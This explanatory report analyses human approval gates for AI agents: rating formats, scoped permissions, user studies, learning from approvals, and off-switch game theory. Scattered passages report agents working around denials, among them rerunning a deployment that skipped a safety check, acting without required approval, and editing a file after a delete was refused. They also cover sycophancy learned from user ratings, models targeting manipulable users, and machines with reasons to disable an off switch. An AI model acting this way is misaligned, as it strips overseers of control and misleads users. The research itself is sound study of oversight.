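Planted tests may also be less effective than a second review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which each case is read twice. Reviewing every action twice at an approval gate would double the work, so a second review is practical mainly for the few actions a filter has already picked out.

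## What richer answers let a reviewer express

Filters, planted tests and second reviewers change which actions people see and how readily they deny them, but each person can still only approve or deny. A richer format lets reviewers give a finer answer to the same question, such as how likely the action is to be harmful, or answer further questions, such as what is wrong with the action, how far the permission extends or what the agent should do instead. Finer answers add little because reviewers can only report distinctions they are able to make. Further questions can add far more information, but mostly about what the user wants rather than whether an action is harmful.

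### How much a rating adds

In the comparison of four approval screens by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the actions were harmful, volunteers who saw the conventional prompt had a d′ of 1.26 and their answers carried 0.13 bits. If they had put their threshold midway between the two bell curves, they would have caught 74% of the harmful actions and denied 26% of the harmless ones:

I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.264) = 0.17 bits

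Two buttons can't convey more than that at this d′ and base rate. A rating could also convey how suspicious the reviewer was. If s is the reviewer's suspicion, measured from the midpoint in standard deviations, the chance that the action is harmful is

p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−d′ × s))

The uncertainty that remains once we know s is h(p(s)). Its average over all the actions is 0.76 bits, so the exact degree of suspicion carries 0.24 bits. Scales with a few steps fall in between:

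| Answer format | Bits per answer |
|---|---|
| Approve or deny, at the volunteers' threshold | 0.13 |
| Approve or deny, at the best threshold | 0.17 |
| Approve, unsure or deny | 0.20 |
| Four-step rating | 0.22 |
| Exact degree of suspicion | 0.24 |

The three-step and four-step figures assume that the reviewer divides the scale well. If so, an "unsure" button would recover about half of the information that the best two-button threshold loses, and a four-step rating would recover most of it. But at a 1% base rate, even reporting the exact degree of suspicion would convey only 0.011 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits for the volunteers' approvals and denials.

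The calculation also assumes that people can report their suspicion accurately. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers how confident they were in each decision and scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a correct decision, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. With the conventional prompt, 68.3% of decisions were correct, so someone who stated 68.3% confidence every time would have scored 0.217. The volunteers scored 0.210, barely better. With the linked ledger, stating the average accuracy every time would have scored 0.155, and the volunteers scored 0.143.

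At face value, the ratings did little to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Overconfidence also worsens a Brier score, and software could correct for it if it were consistent. Still, the result is a reason to expect a confidence rating to provide less than the 0.24 bits in the table.

### How many steps a scale needs

In the early 1950s, psychologists measured how much information people convey when they identify tones, tastes and positions. Listeners never confused two or three pitches but often confused five or more. Their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits however many pitches the experimenters used, which is equivalent to identifying six pitches without error. The limit was about 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness.

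Another of these experiments tested whether the answer format limited how much information people could convey. Observers judged where a pointer lay between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could choose only from the positions in use. Both groups conveyed about the same amount, with a limit near 3.25 bits. The limit came from how well they could tell the positions apart.

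Researchers have reached different conclusions about how many categories a rating scale should have. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, trace the popularity of seven-point scales partly to Miller's 1956 suggestion that people can distinguish about seven levels, plus or minus two. They also cite Garner, who concluded in 1960 that scales convey the most information with more than 20 categories, and Matell and Jacoby, who thought that two could be enough in practice.

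Preston and Colman had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on one with 101. Most repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88 for two categories and 0.86 for three. It peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine categories, then fell to 0.90 for 101. People liked the ten-point scale best. Scales with more categories also agreed slightly better with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant, but those differences could easily be chance. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Notes and Quotes* quotes a similar conclusion, that two or three options are generally too few and there is little to gain beyond nine.

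An approval gate needs fewer rating steps than a restaurant survey. Restaurants range from terrible to excellent, so a finer scale can record more differences between them. At a gate, the rating matters only as evidence of whether what is being reviewed is harmful or harmless. A seven-point scale could hold 2.8 bits, but at a d′ of 1.26 no scale can convey more than 0.24 bits about harm. Four well-placed steps already come close to that limit.

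### Combining ratings from several reviewers

Ratings are more useful when software combines them. Suppose two reviewers each have a d′ of 1.26, make independent errors and use the best threshold for an even mix of actions. Each is right 74% of the time. If they can only approve or deny, the pair is no more accurate than either reviewer alone. When they agree, the second answer doesn't change the decision, and when they disagree, the answers cancel out and the system can do no better than chance.

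Averaging two reviewers' degrees of suspicion raises d′ by a factor of √2, to 1.78, and the pair is then right 81% of the time. A very suspicious reviewer outweighs a colleague who is only mildly reassured. The advantage of averaging over voting shrinks with a third reviewer, because a majority vote can settle disagreements. Three reviewers would be right 83% of the time by majority vote and 86% by averaging.

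These gains depend on reviewers noticing different things and using the scale in the same way. One person's 4 out of 5 may reflect as much suspicion as another's 2. A coding agent usually has only one user, so pooling ratings suits organisations that already send risky actions to several people.

### Corrections and reasons

People can convey much more when they answer several questions. In another of the tone experiments, listeners rated six properties of each sound separately, including its pitch, loudness and location. Together the ratings carried 7.2 bits, nearly three times the limit for pitch alone, although listeners judged each property less accurately than they would have if it were the only one they rated.

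In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. If the agent's command matches ten branches, the user may want to delete any of 1,024 combinations of them, so ticking the right ones could convey up to 10 bits. The low base rate of harmful actions doesn't limit this figure, because the answer is about which branches the user wants to keep.

Editing the command has the same advantage, provided the user can read the command well enough to change it. The edit must also control what runs. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the practitioner had expected. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact inputs the reviewer saw and checks again if those inputs change.

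A reason helps most when the user can't easily write the correction. "That branch belongs to a colleague" and "I meant only the local branches" call for different next steps, but a user who could only approve or deny would give the same denial for both.

By giving a reason, a reviewer can also reject more than the command on the screen. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting an entire approach. Otherwise the agent may try to get the same result another way, as one did in Ji and colleagues' benchmark when it edited a file instead of running the usual delete command.

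### Permission with limits

Other formats let users say how far an approval extends. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-on packages that give agents new skills, offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny". The session option stops repeated prompts for the same kind of access but keeps the limits of the original request, so permission to read one folder doesn't extend to the rest of the disk. The evaluation allowed actions by default and involved no users, so it can't show whether people choose well between the three options.

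Many practitioners want limits on the access they grant. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a system whose prompts let the user choose how broad a permission to grant. It describes each tool call by what the call reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. A call that stays within a limit the user has already approved runs without a prompt. For example, an agent preparing a reply to a customer asks to search for prices, and the user allows searches in the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again. An "always allow" permission for the search tool would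 have let both searches run.

In a test on 984 recorded sequences of actions, ConLeash automatically let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond the permission. It also caught 278 of 291 such calls in 50 real agent sessions. But ConLeash often responds to a caught call by showing the user another prompt, so the protection still depends on how the user answers.

Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and a conventional prompt. They granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit its scope, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The study suggests that people will use narrower permissions if a prompt offers them. It is weaker evidence that these permissions protect people better, because a lasting permission with a badly chosen limit can still let harmful actions through.

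### What agent products offer

Commercial agents mostly let users approve, deny or grant a broad permission. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five of them in late May and early June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

| Agent | What users could choose | Limits on that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes approved actions by itself under "Needs approval" |
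| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Approve access, for example to a folder | No way within the app to withdraw access from a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or deny each action covered by a permission | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Could open the user's Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approve or deny, or switch on an automated reviewer | The automated reviewer covered every tool in a session or none |

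Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot's agent create an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

These products change quickly. By late October 2026, Anthropic was about to make automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

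Research prototypes accept richer instructions but are often worse at letting people change their minds. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six let users write permissions in ordinary language, and five predict permissions from context without asking the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in commercial products, where each "always allow" or session-wide approval widens what the agent may do and nothing systematically narrows it again.

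Wang and colleagues note that production systems usually rely on the agent to follow written instructions, so an agent that has been misled may misread those too. Translating the instructions into code that software enforces would avoid this, but one attempt to generate such rules with a language model missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones.

### Why users reject more plans than single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. People may review more carefully when they see a whole plan and can comment on it, though plans differ from permission requests in several other ways that could also explain the gap.

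A plan contains many decisions, and users can object to any of them. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans without paying any more attention to each step. They may also reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they prefer a different design, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. Changing a plan is easy before the agent starts work, whereas denying a command halfway through can delay the job.

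People who ask for plans may also be more careful, or have harder tasks, than those who don't. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm, so we can't calculate a catch rate from the 39%. To isolate the effect of the format, an experiment would have to randomly assign users to review the same actions, including planted harmful steps, either as a plan or one at a time.

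Plan review still lets a reviewer identify the step they object to, an advantage that doesn't depend on the 39%. In a 16-step plan, identifying the step conveys up to 4 bits that rejecting the whole plan would lose. The main limitation is that the agent may later run a command the plan never mentioned.

### Standing rules compared with case-by-case approval

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The study recruited US residents outside the software industry in August 2026 and analysed data from 113 of them. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described its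 action in plain language.

Thirty-four people approved or denied each action. Another 44 saw only the actions that a language model escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

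| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Automated review, with escalation | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which people saw them, the study estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they didn't reliably save time over such a short day because people also had to set the rules.

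The rules blocked few actions partly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133.

It is harder to explain why people in this group approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it and might have denied those requests anyway. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Ten of the 35 people had a "never" rule for private information, yet the assistant still read the bank transactions of 17 of the 35 (49%), compared with 35% of people in the group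 that reviewed every action.

People may have been less cautious because they felt their rules already protected them, although the study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly high control, so feeling in control didn't indicate better protection.

The experiment compared complete designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The random assignment was also imperfect, because the study later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was 25 points, so the later recruits don't account for the result.

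Overreach here means anything outside the assigned tasks, which isn't always harmful. Among those who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. In real life, their approval would make the call authorised. Adding $12 of travel insurance might also be welcome. It is harder to see reading private messages as harmless, but 74% of those asked in the standing-rules group approved it.

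All the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know which requests would come, and a broad ban can block something useful. A more specific rule, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient, might be easier to commit to. Before a user chooses "ask", an interface could also show examples of the requests they would then have to review.

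### Several small checks in place of one verdict

A gate could also divide one large judgement into smaller ones. A reviewer might be asked whether each branch is out of date instead of whether a cleanup command is safe. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when this kind of review is reliable. In its model, a person checks selected details of a language model's claim, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

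Their example is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking a random requirement has a 5% chance of finding the problem. Fourteen such checks find it about half the time. But if the organiser misjudges 5% of the requirements they check, 14 checks would reject about 75% of schedules with a conflict and 51% of those without one.

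More checks catch more errors but also give a sound claim more chances to fail. Small checks are better than a single verdict only if each is so much easier that the gain in accuracy outweighs the added risk of rejecting sound claims. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which this happens, but they assume the difficulty of each check rather than measure it. Their simulations used language models for both roles. They also cite an experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

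At an approval gate, small checks are suited to catching harm that is visible in one part of an action, such as a colleague's branch in a list of ten. They could make harm harder to see when no single part reveals it. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, every part of the request would pass a separate check.

### Making approval harder to give by reflex

Some formats ask for more than a click to make sure the reviewer has looked at the request. In number matching, someone who approves a sign-in on their phone must type a number that appears on the sign-in screen. If the number has two digits, a person who can't see the screen has a 1% chance of guessing it.

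Number matching works because a person who didn't start the sign-in usually can't see the number. The user of a coding agent normally has the request in front of them, so copying a random number would show only that they were present. To show more, the number would have to depend on the action. For example, the user could type how many branches the command will delete, and someone who expected three would probably notice if they had to type 40.

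Hospitals have tried something similar by asking doctors to give a reason when they override an alert. These reasons have helped hospitals find faulty alerts. For example, if several doctors write that a patient stopped taking a drug months ago, the hospital can correct the record or the rule. But doctors often give perfunctory reasons such as "will monitor", which fits almost any alert and so reveals little about whether the doctor considered this one.

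Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a recommendation, such as by having them decide for themselves first. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations alone did. For the branch deletion, the user could tick the branches they want to delete before seeing the agent's list, and software could point out any difference. This would prompt the user to think and would also record what they want. It works less well when the user has no view of their own, as with an unfamiliar installation script.

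All of these formats take time, and the amount depends on which answers they apply to. Suppose a user approves 97 of 100 requests and denies 3. If a rating takes two seconds, rating every request adds a little over three minutes. If a written reason takes 15 seconds, explaining the three denials adds 45 seconds, while explaining the 97 approvals adds about 24 minutes. Users would probably write the same few words for each approval, so it makes sense to require a reason for an approval only when software has flagged the action as suspicious.

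Asking for a reason only after a denial adds little work overall, but it makes denying slower than approving. A busy reviewer might then approve a doubtful action to avoid the extra typing. The gate can limit this by stopping the action as soon as the reviewer presses "deny" and making the reason optional.

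## What an AI system can learn from approvals and denials

A reviewer's answer decides whether one action runs, but it can also affect what the agent does next, how often it asks for approval in future, and how developers train later models. In each case, the agent or developer has to infer from the answer what the reviewer wanted.

### What a denial leaves open

Suppose a user denies a command to delete old remote branches. The user may object to the goal (they don't want any branches deleted), the method (they want the branches archived first), the target (they meant the local branches), or the timing (they are waiting for a colleague to finish some work). If these four explanations are equally likely, the denial leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about what was wrong. An agent that tries another way of deleting the same branches is right only if the user objected to the method, which has a one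 in four chance.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode that should have asked for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected them.

Agents are designed to look for alternatives when a reviewer denies an action, and users often want them to. Someone who refuses access to a passwords file may be happy for the agent to finish the job without it, or may mean that the agent shouldn't do anything that requires the password. The reviewer's response is "deny" in both cases.

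When Claude Code's classifier denies an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. The instruction should rule out behaviour like a case in Anthropic's incident log, where an agent reran a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents follow the instruction.

Approvals are ambiguous too. In some of its misses, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a new one.

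### How approvals become training labels

A label is the answer attached to a training example. A developer can use approvals as labels for a model that predicts what a user will allow, or as rewards for training the agent itself.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's answers to learn when to ask again. After each decision, it updates a small statistical model with 13 inputs, including the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or denied similar ones. The agent uses this model to score later actions. High-scoring actions run silently, middling ones run but appear in a summary, and the agent asks the developer only about low-scoring ones. Hedwig stores written corrections separately and adds the relevant ones to the agent's instructions for later tasks.

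In a test with simulated developers, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to review, plus two others. Claude Code, which had the same preferences in the form of written rules, asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer who wanted no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none.

The simulated answers were designed to reflect real preferences, so the test can't show what Hedwig would learn from someone who approves by reflex. Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins when their approval rate was 90% or higher. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts, so the average user would meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference because repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines. Hedwig also records how carefully developers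 review changes, which could help, and developers can withdraw a preference it has learned. But they have fewer chances to correct it once it asks less often.

The damage from careless labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. The reviewer in the worked example denies 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones, so 86 of every 100 harmful actions are labeled "approved" in the training data. A system can still learn from the difference between the two denial rates. If an agent makes 1,000 requests of a harmful kind and 1,000 of a harmless kind, this reviewer denies about 136 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones, although the other 864 harmful actions run in the meantime.

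Blind spots are harder to fix. If the reviewer denies a harmful command no more often than a harmless one that looks the same, as with the two "make clean" requests, more data would never teach the system to tell them apart, and it would learn what looks acceptable to the reviewer instead of what is safe.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a model to predict people's decisions about which data an agent may use. Its predictions matched users' decisions 85.1% of the time overall, and 66.9% of the time when it did not have the user's earlier decisions. Because accuracy here is agreement with the user, a model that perfectly predicted a careless user's decisions would reproduce that user's mistakes.

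When developers train an agent on approvals, it can learn to seek approval. OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI started withdrawing it three days after its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal that kept this behaviour in check, so the ratings were probably only one cause. A small trial before the release had suggested that users liked the new model. Such trials partly measure the same ratings, so they are poor at catching a fault that users approve of.

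*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest. An agent trained on approvals might similarly learn which reviewers approve by reflex, or when in a session reviewers stop reading.

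### How many answers it takes to identify a user's wishes

Suppose a user's wishes come down to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent may delete remote branches or install packages. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, or policies. If all are equally likely at first, identifying the right one takes

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

An approval or denial carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least ten answers, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Ten are enough only if each request splits the remaining policies in half.

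By the data-processing inequality, an answer can't reveal more about the policy than it reveals about whether the policy allows the action in question. For the reviewer in the worked example, that is 0.029 bits when half the actions are harmful. The minimum is then

10/0.029 ≈ 345

or roughly 350 answers. If only 1% of actions are harmful, each answer carries 0.0015 bits and the minimum is about 6,700.

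A careful user who has good reason to approve 97% of requests also reveals little per answer. Each answer has an entropy of h(0.03) = 0.19 bits, so conveying 10 bits would take at least 52 answers.

The real numbers would be higher, because noisy answers never make the agent completely certain and the requests that come up in ordinary work aren't chosen to be informative. An agent may ask to run tests 50 times before it first asks to delete a remote branch. After the first few approvals to run tests, it learns almost nothing new about the policy from the rest.

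But some policies are much more common than others, so an agent can start with a good guess. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that people tend to make similar decisions in the same context, which helps explain why their model didn't need a user's history. A user can also write down all ten answers at once, though participants in the overreach study mostly chose "ask" instead.

### A common account of feedback

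Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a single way to interpret many kinds of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, each linked to some behaviour by the machine. They assume that people are more likely to choose an option if they value the behaviour linked to it.

For reward and punishment, which resemble approval and denial, the set has two options. Reward stands for what the machine did, and punishment for an expected behaviour that serves as the standard of comparison. The chance of a reward is

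P(reward) = 1/(1 + e^(−β × (r₁ − r₀)))

where r₁ is the value of what the machine did, r₀ is the value of the expected behaviour, and β is how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0, the answer is a coin toss.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six types of feedback in this way, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. The size of the set limits how much one answer can convey. For a command that would delete ten branches, the limits are:

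| Feedback | Options | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny | Run the command or not | 1 bit |
| Pairwise preference | Two proposed commands | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Five numbers | 2.3 bits |
| Correction | Any combination of the ten branches | 10 bits |
| Written critique | Any text | No fixed limit |

A pairwise preference has the same limit as an approval, but it avoids the problem of a badly placed threshold. If the reviewer in the worked example, whose d′ is 0.78, had to pick the safer of one harmful and one harmless command, they would be right 71% of the time. Their choice would carry 0.13 bits, compared with 0.029 for one of their approvals or denials. They would have to read both commands, so the choice provides 0.065 bits per command, about as much as they could convey by approving and denying with the best threshold. But an agent seldom has two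 commands ready of which exactly one is harmful.

The formula assumes that people make most of their mistakes when the options are close in value. This assumption fails when people approve reflexively. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands. With β = 1, the formula fits that rate only if running such a command is worth ln(0.864/0.136) = 1.85 units more than the alternative. A system that used the formula would conclude that people want dangerous commands to run, unless the system also allowed for answers given without reading.

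### Binary labels compared with marks and critiques

Richer feedback usually takes longer to give, so a fair comparison should hold reviewers' effort constant. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) came close to doing so in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators read pairs of long answers from a small language model. They took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewritten versions.

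Four people compared answers from the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The researchers summarised the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Feedback used in training | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Choice between two answers | 1465 |
| Marks, with only the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Marks, comparing the original with the final rewrite | 1612 |
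| Marks, comparing each rewrite with the one before | 1634 |

The gap between 1465 and 1634 means the model trained on marks would win about 73% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 51% to 81%. Step-by-step rewriting also produced more training examples, 1,303 instead of 277, but it still scored 1620 when the researchers used only 277, so the advantage came mostly from the kind of example. The models trained on marks were first trained on the finished rewrites, but that extra training alone brought no improvement.

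Marking added little time here because annotators had already spent seven minutes reading. They made about ten marks per pair in 36 extra seconds, or roughly 3.5 seconds each. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer a conventional approval prompt, so one 3.5-second mark would add about a fifth to that time.

Explaining a judgment in full takes much longer than making it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that 21 evaluators took an average of 56 to 57 seconds to judge an item and another 275 to 309 seconds to explain their reasoning aloud. They could have judged about six items in the time it took to judge and explain one.

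Critiques can still teach more per item. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to judge which of two answers is better. A model can get this right by guessing. In their tests, even strong models often gave a flawed reason for a correct choice (26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The researchers therefore also rewarded the model for giving reasons similar to those in human critiques.

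Training a judge with human critiques improved its score on all seven benchmarks the researchers used and raised the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. When the researchers used each judge to train another model, the model trained by the judge that had learned from critiques won 52% of comparisons and the other won 39%. Few examples came with human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the reward for the rest. Rewarding the judge's reasons on examples with critiques, and only its choices on the others, worked worse than ignoring the critiques. A gate that collects reasons only for denials could cause a similar problem if a developer trained on its answers.

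Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, replaced human critics with a large language model. A smaller model attempted a problem, received a critique and tried again. The researchers then trained it either to produce the improved answer at the first attempt or to predict the critique. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, these two methods reached 80% and 88% accuracy, compared with 37% for ordinary training on whether each answer was correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the gains were much smaller, with the two methods reaching 55% and 57%, compared with 53% for ordinary training.

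To test whether the critique's content mattered, the researchers replaced it with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. The first of the two methods then worked less well. But in ordinary training that included a second attempt, critiques made little difference to first answers on the puzzles, so the extra information helps only if the training method uses it. The critic was also a far larger model than the learner, so some of the gain may come from the critic's greater knowledge. A user who types only "wrong branch" would help less, though perhaps enough to correct the next command.

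Neither of the last two experiments held labelling cost equal, and none of the experiments used people's approvals of agents' actions. They support asking for a mark or short correction when the reviewer has already read the request, but are weaker evidence for collecting long explanations.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine should ask for approval at all. In its model, the machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. It can act immediately, for a payoff of U, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to permit it, for a payoff of U, or stop it, for a payoff of 0.

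The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person permits an action worth U, and E is the average over the machine's uncertainty. The last term is the payoff from the better of the two choices that don't involve the person.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. A person who always chooses correctly permits the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.9 on average, 0.5 more than acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. The AI system then learns from the person's choice whether U, the action's value, is positive.

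To model human error, they assume that the person permits the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/noise)). In this example, the gain shrinks as the noise grows:

| Noise | Good action stopped | Bad action permitted | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 27% | 1% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 38% | 8% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 45% | 27% | −0.04 |
| Unlimited (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | −0.20 |

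When the gain is negative, the machine does better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

This formula makes people most error-prone when little is at stake, but reviewers at approval gates often make the opposite mistake of permitting the bad action. With a catch rate C and a false-alarm rate F, the gain in this example is 0.5 × C − 0.9 × F. That is 0.28 for Ana, 0.23 for Ben and only 0.04 for the reviewer in the worked example. It is 0 for someone who approves everything, so even a tiny penalty for asking makes it better not to ask. The original game leaves out this penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the original game's main results depend on this omission.

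The gain also depends on how uncertain the machine is. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The first part is large when the machine is uncertain and the person's choice depends strongly on U. The second part is the expected loss if the person overruled the machine just as often but at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people make mistakes, a machine without uncertainty has a reason to disable its off switch. Adding uncertainty indiscriminately doesn't solve this, because a machine that is too unsure of what people want is less useful.

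A machine that learns from approvals can become certain too quickly. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that a kind of action is unwanted and receives two independent approvals. If it assumes the reviewer is as accurate as Ana, the chance falls to 0.4%. If the reviewer is the one in the worked example, the chance should fall only to 8.1%. With the 0.4% estimate, the machine in the example above would value even a flawless answer to its next request at 0.02 instead of about 0.4, and might stop asking for approval.

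### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the machine has no relevant information that the person lacks. Garber and colleagues show that without this assumption, always asking may not be best, even if the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The machine only has information about whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. Each combination is equally likely, and stopping the code is worth 0.

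| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks and the user can't see which code it has, the user does best to permit it only on the new version, for an average payoff of 1. If the machine runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. If the machine could show the user which code it has, the user would permit only the two combinations with a positive payoff, and the average would be 2. Smaller improvements in what the user knows can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases where they give the machine reason to ask less often.

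*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the Off-Switch Game to longer tasks in which the machine chooses between acting and asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private knowledge on both sides. In one example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf will collapse if it grabs an item quickly, but its operator can't see the damage. A safe grab is worth 430 and a dangerous one costs 840. The operator believes there is a 30% chance of danger, so permitting the grab seems worth

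0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49

The operator would therefore permit it if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the outcome, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf collapses.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, the request serves as a warning and the operator stops the grab. A coding agent that requests approval for every shell command can't give that warning by asking, so the screen would have to show the danger. Over repeated rounds, Tong's operator can also learn from the robot's earlier requests and from accidents, if the damage is visible.
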